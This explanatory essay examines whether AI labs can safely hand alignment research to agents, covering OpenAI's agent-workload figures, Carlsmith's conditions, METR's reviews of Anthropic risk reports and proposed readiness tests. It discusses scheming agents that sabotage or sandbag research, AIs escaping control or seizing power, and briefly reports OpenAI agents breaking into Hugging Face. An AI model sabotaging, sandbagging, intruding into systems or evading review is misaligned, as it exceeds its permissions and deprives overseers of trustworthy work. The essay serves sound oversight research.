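AI companies already give agents a large share of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which could also do alignment research.

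### How much agents do unaided

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

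OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so these figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. If researchers learned what agents were bad at and stopped asking for it, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. But the September analysis found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would tend to lower the success rate.

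Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Code is fairly easy to test, so a clear test evidently makes failures easier to notice but doesn't make the task itself easy.

Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate in September, but the figure's meaning depends heavily on what counts as leading. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. It also said that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing goals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report from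 the research group Epoch AI, concludes from early evidence that it cannot.

### Delegating experiments and delegating decisions

None of these figures measures how well an agent would decide whether a model is safe. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

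A lab can delegate part of such a decision without meaning to. At 3.1 days of agent work per human day, a researcher who spent half of each day checking it would have about ten minutes per hour of agent work. Anyone who approves a model after reading mostly the agents' summaries is relying on the agents' judgement of what mattered.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates two milestones that people often confuse. The first comes when AI can safely do every alignment research task at least as well as the best human experts. The second, "hand-off", comes when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Carlsmith argues that a lab could reach the first and still have people supervise the work.

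One reader objected that if the process still requires people, it isn't really automated, and a lab can't use it to turn huge amounts of computing power into research very quickly. Carlsmith answers that people could review the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. That would preserve most of the speed, but this approach works only if the reviewers find the problems, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

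### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith thinks safely automating alignment research requires good enough ways to evaluate the research, AI that isn't scheming (or a way to get safe work out of it if it is), and enough time and resources.

People can evaluate research by examining the work or whoever produced it, and they usually do some of both. A code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still adequate if the employer has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any. For AI, that reason might come from interpretability, or from studying how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still check.

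Scheming would undermine both kinds of evidence. A scheming agent could sabotage its research or "sandbag", deliberately withholding good work that it is able to do. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs able to match top alignment researchers wouldn't be either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled the models of the time. If they were scheming, developers might be able to detect and prevent it. Carlsmith also considers using very strict checks to get useful research from AIs that are still scheming, but calls this scary and says it should be temporary if anyone tries it at all.

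The resources include computing power, money, staff and examples of good alignment research, which are scarce because the field is young. Carlsmith has no clever solution for shortages and says developers simply have to put in the work. They can do so quickly when they want to. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's estimate of the effort its researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, staff moving from other work, and the aftermath of its agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

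Anthropic's April experiment met these conditions for one narrow problem. A server scored the methods, the work cost $18,000, and the result depended little on whether Claude was scheming. If an agent had sabotaged a method, it would probably have scored badly and nobody would have used it. Sandbagging would have been much harder to notice, because nobody knew how high a score the agents could have reached. The conditions are far harder to meet for a safety assessment, because there is no server to score it.

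### Why start with experiments?

Carlsmith would begin by automating empirical alignment research, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong even if reviewers found it convincing. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over other scientists. The inside of a model is far easier to examine and alter than a brain, and experiments on models run at the speed of computers. Many of these experiments need less computing power than research on making models more capable.

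A lab could then use its automated researchers to improve the methods people need for judging conceptual work. One way is to test how well non-experts can supervise an AI, as Bowkis and colleagues also suggest. For example, physicists who know little string theory could try to reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI that is good at string theory but hasn't seen those results. Perhaps they could have two copies of the AI debate each question.

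Working on string theory is still very different from deciding whether a model is safe. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in subjects like philosophy and futurism, which are closer to conceptual alignment research, and suggests some substitutes. One draws on analytic philosophy, where experts often agree on whether an objection is strong even when they disagree about the larger question. Researchers could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. Most ambitiously, they could simulate a small society, have people and AIs predict its future, and then run the simulation to see who was right.

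These are good experiments to give to agents because a program or an expert can check the answers. A lab could benefit from them without trusting the agents' view of safety. Negative results would also be useful, because strong evidence that people can't supervise conceptual research would be a reason to slow down.

### Can a developer show that its models are trustworthy?

Evidence about whoever produced the research matters most when the research itself is hard to check. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for the safety of its models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of these reports.

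One of these reviews covered the model that did the April research. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen some of Anthropic's unpublished material and expected the company to revise the public version.

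In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* addressed the question of trust more directly. By then, Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR found Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment.

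The limited capabilities of today's models are a reasonable basis for using them, but a poor one for handing over more research. A lab wants to hand over more work because its models are becoming more capable, and the more capable they become, the less reassurance their limits provide. To justify handing over more, the lab would need evidence about what the models are trying to do, or safeguards that would still work if they were trying to do harm.

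Carlsmith expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, so there will probably be a period when AI can do the research but can't yet escape. A reader doubted this, suggesting that a huge number of fast-thinking, ruthless AIs might find it easier to seize power than to do good alignment research. Nobody knows how long such a period would last. A lab that relied on it would have to keep measuring what its models could do and be ready to stop delegating before the period ended.

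### Tests of readiness

Researchers have proposed ways to find out whether agents, and the people reviewing them, are ready for more responsibility.

One test is to have a model continue a research project whose outcome people already know but the model doesn't. The closest published example is the Anthropic test described earlier, in which Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test had only 129 sessions, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The judge was another Claude model, which could see how each session ended.

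The test used only moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so it can't show how often a model would make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers go wrong at ten of every hundred steps. A model that does better at 64% of those ten improves about six steps. But if it also chooses worse at a tenth of the other ninety, it makes nine steps worse, and the project is worse off with the model in charge.

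A readiness test should therefore use ordinary moments from a project as well as bad ones. It should also include points where the right decision was to abandon the project or distrust an exciting result, since a safety assessment depends on that kind of judgement. People who had no part in the project could grade the test, ideally along with models from several developers.

Other tests examine the reviewers, like the red-team exercise that Bowkis and colleagues proposed. The essay *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without saying which items are faulty, to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find subtle ones. The author thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work as first designed, but something similar might be worth trying.

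Carlsmith suggests a version that also tests AI assistance. Researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who couldn't spot them unaided, and see whether AI helped them do so.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a lab plants 50 errors in a collection of agents' papers, and the reviewers find 40 of them, along with 12 real errors. If they found the same share (80%) of the real errors, there were 15 in total (12/0.8), and they missed three. But real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If the reviewers found only 40% of them, there were 30, and they missed 18.

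A lab learns more when reviewers do badly at finding planted errors than when they do well. If reviewers miss half of the errors, they aren't ready to rely on that research for a safety decision. Finding every error shows only that they can find the kinds of errors someone thought to plant.

The lab should also decide in advance what it will do if the agents fail the test. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent, and suggests that governments might draw a line just before AI takes over most of the research. The agents would probably look most useful at that point, and a lab with no agreed standard could easily excuse a poor test result.

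### The case for waiting

These tests are meant for labs that plan to keep building more capable AI and need to know how much of the alignment work to give it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, questioned that plan in June 2026. Irving would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet and treats automated alignment research as a backup.

Irving takes this backup seriously. He and other researchers are starting Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to invest heavily in automation. The founders want reasons to believe that an AI will be safe before anyone trains it, and they think the AI companies' mostly experimental work is unlikely to provide those reasons. They hope that combining theory with experiments will subject agents' ideas to two different tests. But they expect their proofs to apply only to simplified cases and aren't confident that automation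 will work in time, even if the agents aren't scheming.

Some people inside the companies also want to go more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI said in September that nobody could assume alignment would keep pace with capability, and that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

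The main argument against relying on delay is that the delay may be too short. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take people 12 hours. If that rate held for two more years, AI could complete tasks that take people about 19 working weeks. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long global pause, so human researchers working alone could have too little time.

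A longer delay in building dangerously capable AI would also reduce the need for automation, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining alignment work would take today's researchers ten years, and that dangerously capable AI is three years away. Without agents, they would need a seven-year delay. If agents doubled the speed of the research, it would take five years and need only a two-year delay. With no delay, agents would have to more than triple the speed.

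That calculation counts only real progress. If agents produce twice as many papers but the extra ones contain unnoticed mistakes, the work still takes ten years. A lab that believed it had doubled its speed would stop waiting five years too soon. This is a good reason to treat delay as more than a fallback. Carlsmith, who wants labs to try very hard to automate alignment research, thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if they succeeded.

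Getting that time would be difficult. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Limits on one model may also just move the work to another. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. The next week, computing power for the Astra experiments it tracked fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to the computing power that new restrictions free up. Some of it could go to alignment experiments, but only if someone allocates it to them.
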